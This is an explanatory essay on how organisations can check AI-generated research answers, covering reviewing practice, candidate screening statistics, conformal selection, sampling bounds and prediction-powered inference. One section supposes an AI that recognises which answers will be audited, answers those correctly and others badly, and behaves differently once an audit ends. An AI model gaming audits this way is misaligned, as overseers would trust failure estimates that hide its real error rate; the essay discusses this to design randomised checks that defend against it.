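The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and they approved most of the extra work without it.

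The company didn't get faster at careful review, either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours in total. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell because more changes skipped this kind of review, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically. The shift was partly a management decision, so tired or careless reviewers can't fully explain it.

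Misplaced trust in AI doesn't explain it well either. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Both kinds got less review as the volume grew.

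Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas lower quality would probably have increased them. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, after He and colleagues adjusted for how busy those authors were. The share of pull requests that were merged fell by six percentage points, which they consider a slight drift, but this is weak evidence about quality when the review itself has become more lenient.

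The study therefore supports the fear that people check less when there is more output than they have time to review. It doesn't show that the missing checks did serious damage, although reverts would miss many hidden defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company measured merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of human review.

Results from open-source software are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five AI agents merged faster on average than those from people, but pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments.

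Code review is also an imperfect guide to laboratory testing. A reviewer judges a change by reading it, much as an expert judges a hypothesis, while running the program is closer to doing the experiment. A company that skips the review can still run automatic tests within minutes, but a laboratory that skips an experiment often has no comparable check.

### AI developers that no longer read the code

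The closest documented cases among research organizations are AI companies, whose research is mostly code and computer experiments. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

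These remarks by individuals don't show how often unread code caused a wrong result. Bodkin and colleagues also report that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Fewer comments per line could mean less careful review, or just longer and more repetitive code.

They propose audits in which independent examiners ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the work stops until they can. Skipping a check would then set back the team that skipped it, even if the resulting error would have harmed someone else.

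### When skipping is the better choice

Testing every answer can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose there are 1,000 answers like the one in the opening example, except that each error costs only 20. Acting on all of them without tests yields 88,000 on average, while testing them all first yields 80,000. A laboratory that can run only 40 tests a week would do better to save them for answers whose errors would be expensive.

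An error often costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. If a wrong answer costs 5 a week until someone notices it, and the AI is right 90% of the time, a test costing 10 is worthwhile only when errors would go unnoticed for more than 20 weeks. For an organization that bears only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to 100 weeks. Long feedback delays therefore add to the loss even when waiting takes up no expert's time.

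Sometimes the easiest way to test an answer is to use it. A chemist can test an AI's suggested reaction conditions by running the reaction, and usually loses only some time and chemicals if they fail. Software companies also often lose little from a bad change because they can undo it, which may be one reason why less thorough review did so little visible damage at the company that He and colleagues studied.

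Errors with drugs can be serious, permanent and slow to appear. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The risk depends as much on how an answer is used as on the field. Peltz's laboratory used only some organoids and a few weeks' work to test Co-Scientist's suggestion of DNMT1. If a company had taken the same suggestion straight to patients, the drug might have harmed them before anyone knew it was toxic.

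## Testing only the top-ranked candidates

A laboratory that can test only a few of its candidates usually starts with the ones that look most likely to work. A program scores each candidate, and the laboratory tests those that score above some cut-off. The scores may come from a physical simulation, a model trained on past experiments or an AI asked to rate the candidates. How much this helps depends on the base rate and on the score's *sensitivity*, which is the share of good candidates that score above the cut-off, and *specificity*, which is the share of bad candidates that score below it.

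Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, a base rate of 1%. A score with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 bad candidates, or 495. The laboratory now has 585 flagged candidates, of which 90, about 15%, are good. In general, the share of flagged candidates that are good is

base rate × sensitivity / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

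If the laboratory tests 200 of the 585 flagged candidates, chosen at random, it will find about 31 good ones. Testing 200 of the original 10,000 at random would find about two, so the score makes each test about 15 times as productive. But the laboratory still misses about 69 of the 100 good candidates. The score rejected ten of these, and the other 59 or so were flagged but not tested.

The score is right about 95% of the time, but most flagged candidates are bad because there are 99 bad candidates for every good one. Better specificity therefore helps much more than better sensitivity. A sensitivity of 100% would raise the share of good candidates on the list only from 15% to 17%. A specificity of 99% would raise it to 48% and shorten the list to 189 candidates, all of which the laboratory could test.

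A lower base rate does the opposite. If only one candidate in a thousand were good, fewer than 2% of the flagged candidates would be good, and 200 tests would find three or four. The blogger medchemash writes in *Virtual screening. Validated* that hit rates between 0.1% and 1% are not uncommon in drug discovery.

### Why the top of a long list disappoints

Laboratories usually test the highest-scoring candidates rather than a random sample of those flagged, and these candidates tend to be worse than their scores suggest. A candidate can score very highly because it is very good or because the program has overrated it, and the highest score in a long list usually reflects both.

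Suppose candidates' quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error with the same spread. Then, on average, half of any score is quality and half is error. The table shows what happens to the top-scoring candidate as the list grows.

| Candidates in the list | Average top score | Average quality of that candidate |
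|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A longer list gives the laboratory a better top candidate, but that candidate's score overstates its quality by 3.4 instead of 1.8.

If a scoring program makes very large errors more often than a bell curve would predict, candidates it has greatly overrated will fill the top places in a long enough list, and they may be worse than those further down. The problem can also arise when an AI designs candidates to score well, because its search leads towards whatever the program overrates. Ding warns that protein designs can become tuned to the biases of the structure predictor that scores them.

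### Artefacts among a billion molecules

Docking programs try out ways of fitting a molecule into a pocket on a protein and score the fit. They can work through catalogues of molecules that nobody has made but suppliers could make on demand. Since 2016, the number of readily available molecules has grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion.

In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) studied how the top of the ranking changes as the catalogue grows. They docked hundreds of millions of molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor and more than a billion against each of the sigma-2 and 5-HT2A receptors. From these they drew random subsets of increasing size, starting at 100,000 molecules, with 30 draws at each size. They looked at the best 5,000 scores in each subset.

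These scores improved by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. The very best scores improved faster, but when Lyu and colleagues inspected the top-ranked molecules, they found that many owed their scores to flaws in the program. Some had strained, unrealistic shapes. For others, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip water from the molecule, or had put a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, more than 98% of the top 100 had a misplaced hydrogen. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

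Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artefact rate of one in 100,000. A list of a million molecules then contains ten artefacts, which take up at most ten of the top 100 places. A list of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100 many times over. They point out that this would not matter if the number of tests grew with the list. If a laboratory tested the top 100,000 molecules instead of the top 100, artefacts would again make up only 10% of them.

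Chemists can correct a flaw in the program once they know about it, but the flaws that matter differ from one protein to the next and are too rare to show up in the small trial runs that usually precede a large screen. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest spreading the tests down the ranking. With 100 tests, a laboratory would take 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank one million. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Quality falls only slightly, because the top million molecules in a list of a billion may have very similar scores.

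Spreading the tests across the ranking doesn't help with ordinary overestimates, which occur throughout it. Lyu and colleagues also suggest rescoring the top molecules with a second program, which would remove artefacts caused by a flaw that only the first program has.

### Longer lists or more tests

Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, later had molecules made and tested to see whether longer lists produce better candidates. In *The impact of Library Size and Scale of Testing on Virtual Screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2024), the group docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. An earlier screen had docked 99 million molecules against the same enzyme and tested 44.

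In the earlier screen, five of the 44 molecules inhibited the enzyme, a hit rate of 11.4%. In the larger one, 1,296 tested molecules behaved well in the experiment and ranked in the top 1% by score, and 290 of these (22.4%) were inhibitors. These counts come from medchemash, who also reports that the larger screen's hit rate rises to 47.7% when only 44 molecules from each screen are compared.

The earlier figure is uncertain because five hits out of 44 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. Liu and colleagues examined this problem by drawing smaller samples from their 1,521 molecules. The hit rate varied widely between samples of a few dozen. It stabilized only in samples of several hundred, as the version published in 2025 also reports.

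The larger screen found 58 times as many inhibitors, mostly because it tested about 29 times as many molecules. The hit rate only doubled. The ranking was still useful, since molecules with better scores were more likely to work across the range that Liu and colleagues tested. But a laboratory that could test only the top 44 molecules would have missed hundreds of inhibitors. The inhibitors counted here include molecules that work only at concentrations approaching 400 micromolar, which makes them far too weak for most drugs.

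Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 13.2 billion molecules in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. They chose 303 high-scoring molecules. The supplier made 241 of them, and 106 of those inhibited the enzyme. To compare the two sets more fairly, they took 187 of the new molecules and the 187 best-scoring molecules from the 1.7-billion-molecule screen. The new set contained 27 inhibitors effective below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 in the older set.

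The strongest inhibitor that Mailhot and colleagues mention from the screen of 1.7 billion molecules ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested. A laboratory that had stopped at 187 tests would have missed it, and its best find would have been about half as potent.

ChemSTEP, a new search method, reduces the computing but not the laboratory work. It docks a random sample, looks for molecules that resemble the best scorers, docks those and repeats. In simulated searches of a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found about 92% of the top scorers after selecting 0.5% of the library for docking.

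Mailhot and colleagues know this enzyme unusually well and caution that other proteins may give different results. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a study of another protein, also reports more potent candidates from a list of 2.6 billion molecules than from a list of 7 million, but the study tested only 34 molecules from the smaller list.

### Bayesian optimization

Unlike working down a fixed ranking, *Bayesian optimization* uses early results to choose later tests. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts a result, *μ*, for each untested candidate, with an uncertainty, *σ*. A rule combines the two into a value for testing that candidate. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest value, adds the result to the data, refits the model and chooses again.

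One common rule, called expected improvement, works out how far a candidate would beat the best result so far, *f*, on average, counting any result below *f* as zero:

(*μ* − *f*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *f*)/*σ*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*.

Suppose a chemist's best recipe so far gives a yield of 70%. The model predicts 72% for recipe A, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 68% for recipe B, with an uncertainty of 10 points. If she ranked the recipes by predicted yield, she would test A, which will almost certainly be a little better than 70%. If she chose by expected improvement, she would test B, because its expected improvement is 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 for A. B will probably yield less than 70%, but it might yield much more.

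The method depends on similar candidates giving similar results and on the model assigning high uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong. It works best when each result arrives before the laboratory has to choose the next test, but a laboratory with slow experiments can test a batch of candidates in each round.

The model's predictions for a new kind of candidate should be very uncertain, so the rule will often recommend testing a few. The rule can fail when a candidate's description resembles those of known candidates but the candidate behaves differently. The model may then predict a poor result with little uncertainty, and the laboratory may never test the candidate and discover the mistake. Chemists use the term "activity cliff" for a small change to a molecule that causes a large change in its effect. Mailhot and colleagues list activity cliffs as a possible weakness of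 ChemSTEP, which also relies on similarity.

Computer searches use a related approach, active learning, to avoid docking every molecule in a catalogue. *Docking-score landscapes shape active-learning performance across Vina, Glide, and SILCS* reports a test on 1.29 million compounds in which a model chose batches of 5,200 to dock. After six rounds, the search had covered 2.5% of the compounds. The number of top scorers it found depended on which docking program supplied the scores. A laboratory running 40 tests a week would need two and a half years to test a single batch of that size, so it would have to learn from far fewer results.

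### Conformal selection

Bayesian optimization searches for the best candidate but does not guarantee a limit on how many of the candidates it selects will fail. *Conformal selection* produces a list of candidates and limits the expected share of false positives on it, for example to 20%.

The laboratory needs a *calibration set*: candidates that it has already tested but whose results it did not use to train the scoring model. For each new candidate, it counts the failures in the calibration set that scored at least as high. If there are *r* of these among *n* calibration candidates, the new candidate's *p*-value is

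(1 + *r*) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p*-value means that bad candidates rarely score so well. The laboratory sorts the *m* new candidates by *p*-value, smallest first. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is no more than 0.2 × *k*/*m*, and selects the first *k* candidates.

The calibration set can require many tests. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 candidates are good. Suppose the laboratory uses all 200 of its tests on a calibration set. Even a new candidate that outscores every failure in the set has a *p*-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. At least 249 candidates would have to score that well before the laboratory could select any. With only 100 good candidates, it will usually select none. With a calibration set of 1,000, only 50 candidates would have to score that well, which a good scoring model could achieve.

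The limit on false positives holds even when the scoring model is bad. A poor model leads to a short or empty list rather than one full of errors. But the calibration candidates and the new ones must come from the same source, as if someone had shuffled them together before deciding which to test. This rules out results from earlier top-ranked candidates, because the laboratory chose those for their high scores, and candidates picked by Bayesian optimization, for a similar reason. A random sample meets the requirement, which is one reason to test some candidates that look unpromising.

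This assumption fails if an updated AI proposes a new kind of molecule whose failures score higher than the old failures did. The new molecules' *p*-values will then be too small, and the list may contain far more false positives than the laboratory meant to allow. The laboratory will not be able to detect this from the calculation.

The limit also applies to the whole list, averaged over many uses, not to its top-ranked candidates. In Lyu and colleagues' example, a list selected from a billion molecules could run to millions. The 10,000 artefacts would be a tiny share of that list but could still fill all of the top 100 places. A candidate counts as a true positive if it passes the test used for calibration, regardless of that test's predictive validity.

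*Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes using a related method, conformal prediction, to decide which molecules in a very large catalogue are worth docking. The researchers trained their models on a million randomly chosen molecules that they had already docked. They controlled errors in predicting docking scores, so even a perfect prediction would not show whether a molecule binds to the protein.

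### AI judges as rankers

Many hypotheses have no equivalent of a docking score, so an organization might ask a language model to rank them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared such rankings with scientists' opinions. They took research puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses about the puzzles from their own preprints, judging how novel, feasible and likely to be true the hypotheses were and whether they would want to adopt them.

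Three AI models received the same rating instructions, but none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale, so they separate candidates poorly. Bao and colleagues gave a range of existing automated evaluators pairs of hypotheses and asked which one the scientist had found more novel. The evaluators did about as well as chance.

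The correlation of 0.35 that Bao and colleagues measured was with expert opinion, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that expert opinions of AI research proposals usually correlated only weakly with how the projects turned out. A correlation of 0.35 with true quality could still be useful. Under the bell-curve assumption, the top-rated of 1,000 candidates would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 if the ratings were perfect.

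AI can learn to imitate those opinions more closely. Bao and colleagues trained a mid-sized language model on the scientists' ratings. In 62% to 69% of pairs of hypotheses from biology and social science, the model then picked the one the scientist had rated higher. Human reviewers agree with each other on about 61% of pairs, though that figure comes from conference papers. The scientists favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, so a model that imitates them may rank unfamiliar but correct ideas too low.

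### Letting an AI reject only what it is sure about

An AI judge can also filter out bad candidates without trying to rank the good ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that throwing away a rare correct answer is worse than having an expert read a wrong one. They limit the share of correct answers that the AI may reject, for instance to 5%, and then try to make it reject as many wrong answers as possible. The average number of answers an expert must review to find one correct answer is

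1 + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) / (base rate × sensitivity)

For the example at the start of this section, this gives 6.5, which is the 585 flagged candidates divided by the 90 good ones.

The OSVerify system splits the work of checking a mathematical proof between two AI components. One searches the whole proof for possible errors, then searches smaller and smaller pieces of it. The other examines each suspected error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof if it confirms one such error.

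Nie and colleagues tested it on three sets of mathematics problems with known solutions hidden from the AI. When at most 5% of correct solutions could be rejected, a single AI judge could not reject any wrong solutions on two of the three sets. On the research-level set, using the model gpt-oss-120b, a vote among repeated judgments rejected 36% of the wrong solutions. OSVerify rejected 58%, and 62% after further training of the component that examines errors. If 1% of solutions were correct, an expert would have to read about 68 solutions for each correct one after the vote. The trained OSVerify would reduce that to about 40, of which 39 would still be wrong.

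The researchers deliberately used models that were weak for the difficulty of the problems, and stronger ones may filter better. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they gave it. But they set the cut-off using problems whose answers they knew, and a laboratory would have to test some candidates to set its own. Laboratory proposals are also harder to filter by reading than proofs are. A wrong proof contains an error in its text, but a well-reasoned drug proposal can still fail because of something in the cell that nobody has measured.

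Even an accurate filter can only choose from the candidates it receives. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether stricter checking leads to better discoveries in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*. They fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting the main data, and used exact computer programs as checkers so that errors by an AI judge could not affect the result. In each session, a very small language model wrote 20 rules for a scheduling problem and a random generator produced another 20. Checkers of three levels of strictness screened both sets. The best surviving rule from each was then tested once on new data.

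Chen and colleagues ran 100 of these sessions on factory scheduling and 100 on sharing out computing work from vehicles. They predicted that the language model's lead over the random generator would grow as the checks became stricter. The lead did not grow significantly on factory scheduling, and it shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 on their scale for the vehicle problem.

This is weak evidence against strict checking in general, because the checkers differed less than Chen and colleagues intended. The two less strict checkers chose the same rule in 199 of 200 sessions. In a separate trial on factory scheduling, even the strictest checker rejected only 11% of a set of deliberately varied rules.

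The contents of the pool seemed to matter more. In about half the sessions, the best random rule beat the language model's best rule. An unplanned analysis by Chen and colleagues suggested that combining the two pools would have significantly improved the factory schedules. A stronger language model might gain less from random additions. Chen and colleagues have registered a follow-up experiment that varies the mix of candidates but keeps the same checker.

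## Testing a random sample and trusting the rest

The hit rate among top-ranked candidates is usually higher than the hit rate in the rest of the list. An organization that wants to act on candidates it hasn't tested therefore needs to test a sample in which every candidate has the same chance of selection.

Picking a few answers that look typical doesn't produce a random sample. In its sampling rules, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2010) warns that haphazard selection is generally not enough and suggests using tools such as random number tables to remove personal bias.

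### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of an AI's answers are wrong. If a laboratory tests *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run without failures would have been less than a one-in-20 event. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

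For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. If the AI has given 30,000 answers, up to 300 of them could still be wrong. A laboratory that can run 40 tests a week would need about two months to run those 300 tests, and nearly a year and a half to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

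In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations caused no deaths or even no complications. They give it for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples the rule is too pessimistic. After five tests with no failures, for example, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 60%, when the correct figure is 45%.

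The bound depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the number of answers. With 3 million answers, 300 clean tests would still give a bound of 1%, which would allow for up to 30,000 wrong answers. An organization that keeps its sample the same size while its AI produces more answers can accumulate errors without its audit results getting any worse.

The rule also applies to failures. If 300 randomly chosen drug candidates all fail, up to 1% of the rest may still work, which would be as many as about 300 useful drugs in a list of 30,000.

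*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious figure such as an upper bound can backfire when it is used in later decisions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the expected rate after 300 clean tests is 1/302, or about 0.33%. At that rate, a test that costs 10 is worth running only if a failure would cost more than about 3,000, whereas the upper bound of 1% would put the threshold at 1,000.

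Combining several bounds exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a project relies on two kinds of answer, and each kind has passed 300 tests without a failure. Adding the two 1% bounds gives 2%, but if both failure rates were 1%, both samples would be free of failures only about once in 400 attempts.

All these figures are correct only if the test catches every wrong answer. If it catches only half of them, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 tests with no failures.

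### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers have long had to judge products they can't test individually. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US military first used acceptance sampling on bullets in the Second World War. It couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but shipping them all untested would have risked malfunctions in battle.

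An inspector takes a random sample of *n* items from a batch, or *lot*, and accepts the lot if no more than *c* of them, the *acceptance number*, are defective. Minitab's statistical software guide, *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, gives an example with a sample of 52 and an acceptance number of 2. This plan suits a manufacturer that considers a lot acceptable if 1.5% of its items are defective and unacceptable if 10% are.

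The inspector may make the error of rejecting a good lot, which is the *producer's risk*, or of accepting a bad one, which is the *consumer's risk*. Under Minitab's plan, a lot that is 1.5% defective has about a 4% chance of rejection, and a lot that is 10% defective has about a 10% chance of acceptance. A lot that is 5% defective passes about half the time.

Requiring 300 tests with no failures is also an acceptance plan, with *c* set to zero. It protects the consumer well, but the producer risks having a good set rejected. Even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong, the plan would reject the whole set about a quarter of the time.

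NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes a common procedure in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. With this procedure, Minitab's plan would require an average of about 512 inspections per lot for lots of 1,000 that are 5% defective, and about 2.4% of the items leaving the factory would still be defective. A laboratory that can run 40 tests a week would need an average of about 13 weeks per lot, so it would probably have to discard the rejected answers or ask the AI for new ones.

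### Where AI answers differ from bullets

*7 CFR Part 43*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a lot as units of the same size, type and style, made under essentially the same conditions. A set of AI answers about liver fibrosis might contain an approved drug, a molecule nobody has made and a theory about collagen, and these kinds of answers could fail at very different rates.

If the laboratory draws its sample at random from a fixed set of answers, the bound holds for the whole set, however varied the answers are. But the overall failure rate can be below 1% even if all of the few answers about new molecules fail.

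The other difference is that an AI's output may not come from a stable process. Its developer may update the model, or its users may start asking harder questions. If either happens, a clean sample of last month's answers doesn't guarantee that this month's are reliable.

Factory standards can reduce testing because they assume that goods keep coming from the same source. The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers a series of lots from a single process or supplier. It allows inspectors to test less after a run of good results, and even to skip some lots, but requires more testing if defects increase. An AI update could break this continuity and lower the quality of the answers just when the laboratory has cut back its testing. The laboratory could guard against this by returning to a full sample after every update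 or change in the questions.

Besides detecting bad lots, sampling is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the supplier to maintain quality, according to the 1999 edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*. Sampling an AI's answers creates that pressure only if the AI's developer loses something when a laboratory rejects them.

### Testing more where errors matter more

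A laboratory can divide the answers into groups, or *strata*, and draw a random sample from each. Harold Dodge, a founder of acceptance sampling, described a similar idea in 1942. In the passage NIST quotes, he says inspectors should check more when the product is important and less when its quality has been good.

Suppose a laboratory has 30,000 answers and can run 300 tests. It groups the answers by how novel they are and how much harm an error would do. The table compares two ways of dividing the tests among the groups and gives the 95% upper bound on each group's error rate if no test finds an error.

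| Group | Answers | Tests in proportion to size | Upper bound | Tests weighted by risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, low stakes | 24,000 | 240 | 1.2% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Novel, low stakes | 4,000 | 40 | 7.2% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Familiar, high stakes | 1,500 | 15 | 18% | 80 | 3.7% |
| Novel, high stakes | 500 | 5 | 45% | 120 | 2.5% |

Under proportional allocation, the most dangerous group could contain up to about 225 wrong answers. Weighting the tests by risk reduces this limit to about 12, but raises the number of possible errors among familiar, low-stakes answers from about 300 to 1,400. That may be acceptable if those errors are easy to undo.

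To estimate the overall failure rate from the weighted sample, the laboratory has to adjust for the size of each group. Suppose it finds 2, 5, 4 and 12 failures in the four groups, in the order of the table. That is 23 failures in 300 tests, or 7.7%, but high-stakes answers make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its total number of answers and adding the results gives about 1,485 failures in 30,000 answers, or 5.0%.

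*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups AI outputs by how confident an AI judge is about them, rather than by novelty. It notes that proportional allocation doesn't give priority to the groups with the most uncertain estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Laboratories often have a prediction for every candidate but measurements for only a few. An average of the predictions will be wrong if they tend to be too high or too low, and an average of the measurements ignores everything the predictions could add. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by estimating the average as

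average prediction for the untested candidates + average of (measured − predicted) for the tested ones

Suppose an AI predicts the yields of 10,000 chemical reactions, and the predictions average 72%. A laboratory runs 100 more reactions drawn at random from the same source, and their yields average 6 percentage points lower than predicted. The estimated average yield for the 10,000 is therefore 66%.

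The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*σ*²ₑ/*n* + *σ*²ₚ/*N*)

where *σ*ₑ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors, *σ*ₚ is that of the predictions, *n* is the number of tested reactions and *N* is the number of untested ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points and the predictions 18, the margin is 1.6 points. If the yields themselves have a standard deviation of 20, the 100 measurements alone would give a margin of 3.9 points, and the laboratory would need about 600 to match the combined estimate.

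Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb based on *R*², the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 0.5 halves the number of measurements needed, and an *R*² of 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%.

The savings can be small when successes are rare. For a score with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the formulas that Chen, Guo and Li give for yes-or-no outcomes give an *R*² of 0.72 if half of all candidates are good, but only 0.13 if 1% are good. At 1%, a laboratory would still need 87 tests where it would otherwise have needed 100. Very poor predictions can make the original method less precise than using the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by giving the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

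**Prediction-powered inference supports conclusions about averages, not about individual answers.** The chemist in the example can be fairly sure that the average yield is between 64% and 68%, but any one of the untested reactions might yield nothing. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) caution that a narrow margin of error shows only that the predictions contain useful information, not that they are reliable.

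The method also requires a model that hasn't learned from the measurements used to correct its predictions. Song and colleagues used house-price data to test what happens when it has. In one set-up, they trained a model on 2,000 houses and used 1,000 of the same houses for the correction. For some of the quantities they estimated, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time.

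Tested and untested candidates must also come from the same population, unless the laboratory adjusts for the difference. According to *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026), earlier versions of the method had no general way to make this adjustment. The paper proposes some general ways to make it, but a laboratory still has to know how its untested candidates differ from the tested ones.

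### Rare errors with severe consequences

Suppose three of the 30,000 answers would cause a disaster. A random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. The laboratory would have to test about 19,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Whether the organization should test everything depends on how much each disaster would cost. Testing all 30,000 answers at 10 each costs 300,000. If each disaster would cost a million, testing everything would save far more than that. But the organization probably wouldn't know this, because 97% of the time its sample would contain no disasters.

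Stratified sampling helps if someone can tell which kinds of answer could be disastrous. The laboratory can then test every answer of those kinds before anyone uses it. Stratified sampling doesn't help with a danger nobody has thought of, such as a side effect in a drug that looks ordinary. The laboratory also can't rule out such a danger by sampling the low-stakes group, because it deliberately tests few answers there.

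### When the AI can tell which answers the laboratory will test

The rule of three assumes that the laboratory is as likely to test a wrong answer as a right one. Suppose an AI can recognize the 300 answers the laboratory will test, and gets all of those right but half of the other 29,700 wrong. The laboratory will calculate an upper bound of 1%, while the true failure rate is 49.5%. Testing more answers that the AI can recognize would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

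This can happen without intent to deceive. If a laboratory tests only molecules that are easy to make, and the developer trains the AI on the results, the AI may become reliable for those molecules but remain unreliable for the others.

Song and colleagues produced a similar bias in the housing data by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to enter the measured sample. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including ordinary analysis of the measurements alone. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Their experiment didn't include an AI that anticipated tests, but it shows that estimates can go badly wrong when the outcome affects which cases people measure.

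A laboratory can prevent this by having the AI commit to all its answers before anyone chooses which to test. The laboratory stores a copy of the answers that nobody can change, then selects some to test using random numbers that the AI could not have known or predicted. The AI has no way to be accurate only on the tested answers, because nobody has selected them when it answers. The counterfactual oracle, a proposed design for a safe question-answering AI, also relies on hidden random checks.

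Late selection works even if the AI knows the overall testing plan. The AI may be less accurate on low-stakes answers because it has learned that the laboratory tests few of them, but a random sample of those answers will still give a valid estimate of their failure rate. The estimate covers only the answers that were in the set when the laboratory selected the sample. An AI that knows the audit has ended may behave differently afterwards.

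The laboratory also has to account for every answer it selects. Suppose it draws 300 molecules, can't make 60 of them and finds that the other 240 all pass. If it ignores the missing 60, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%. If all 60 would have failed, the failure rate in the sample is 20%. In the largest of the AmpC docking studies, the supplier failed to make a similar share of the chosen molecules, about a fifth. Answers that are too slow or dangerous to test need a separate group, since a random sample of the other answers can't certify them.

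### Splitting a fixed budget

Testing a random sample measures how reliable the whole set is, but it finds fewer working candidates than testing the top-ranked ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 400 of 10,000 candidates, and that 20% of all the candidates work, compared with 45% of the top-ranked 400. Testing the top 400 would find 180 working candidates, while testing the top 300 and a random 100 would find about 155.

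In return for losing those 25 candidates, the laboratory gets an estimate of how many of the 10,000 work. If 20 of the random 100 work, the estimate is 2,000, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 2,800. The laboratory also learns that the ranking more than doubles the hit rate, and it can use the 100 results as a calibration set for conformal selection.

Each additional random test adds less precision than the last. The estimated share of working candidates would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 25 random tests, 8 with 100, and 4 with 400. A laboratory could therefore start with a small random sample and enlarge it only if a more precise estimate would change what it does.

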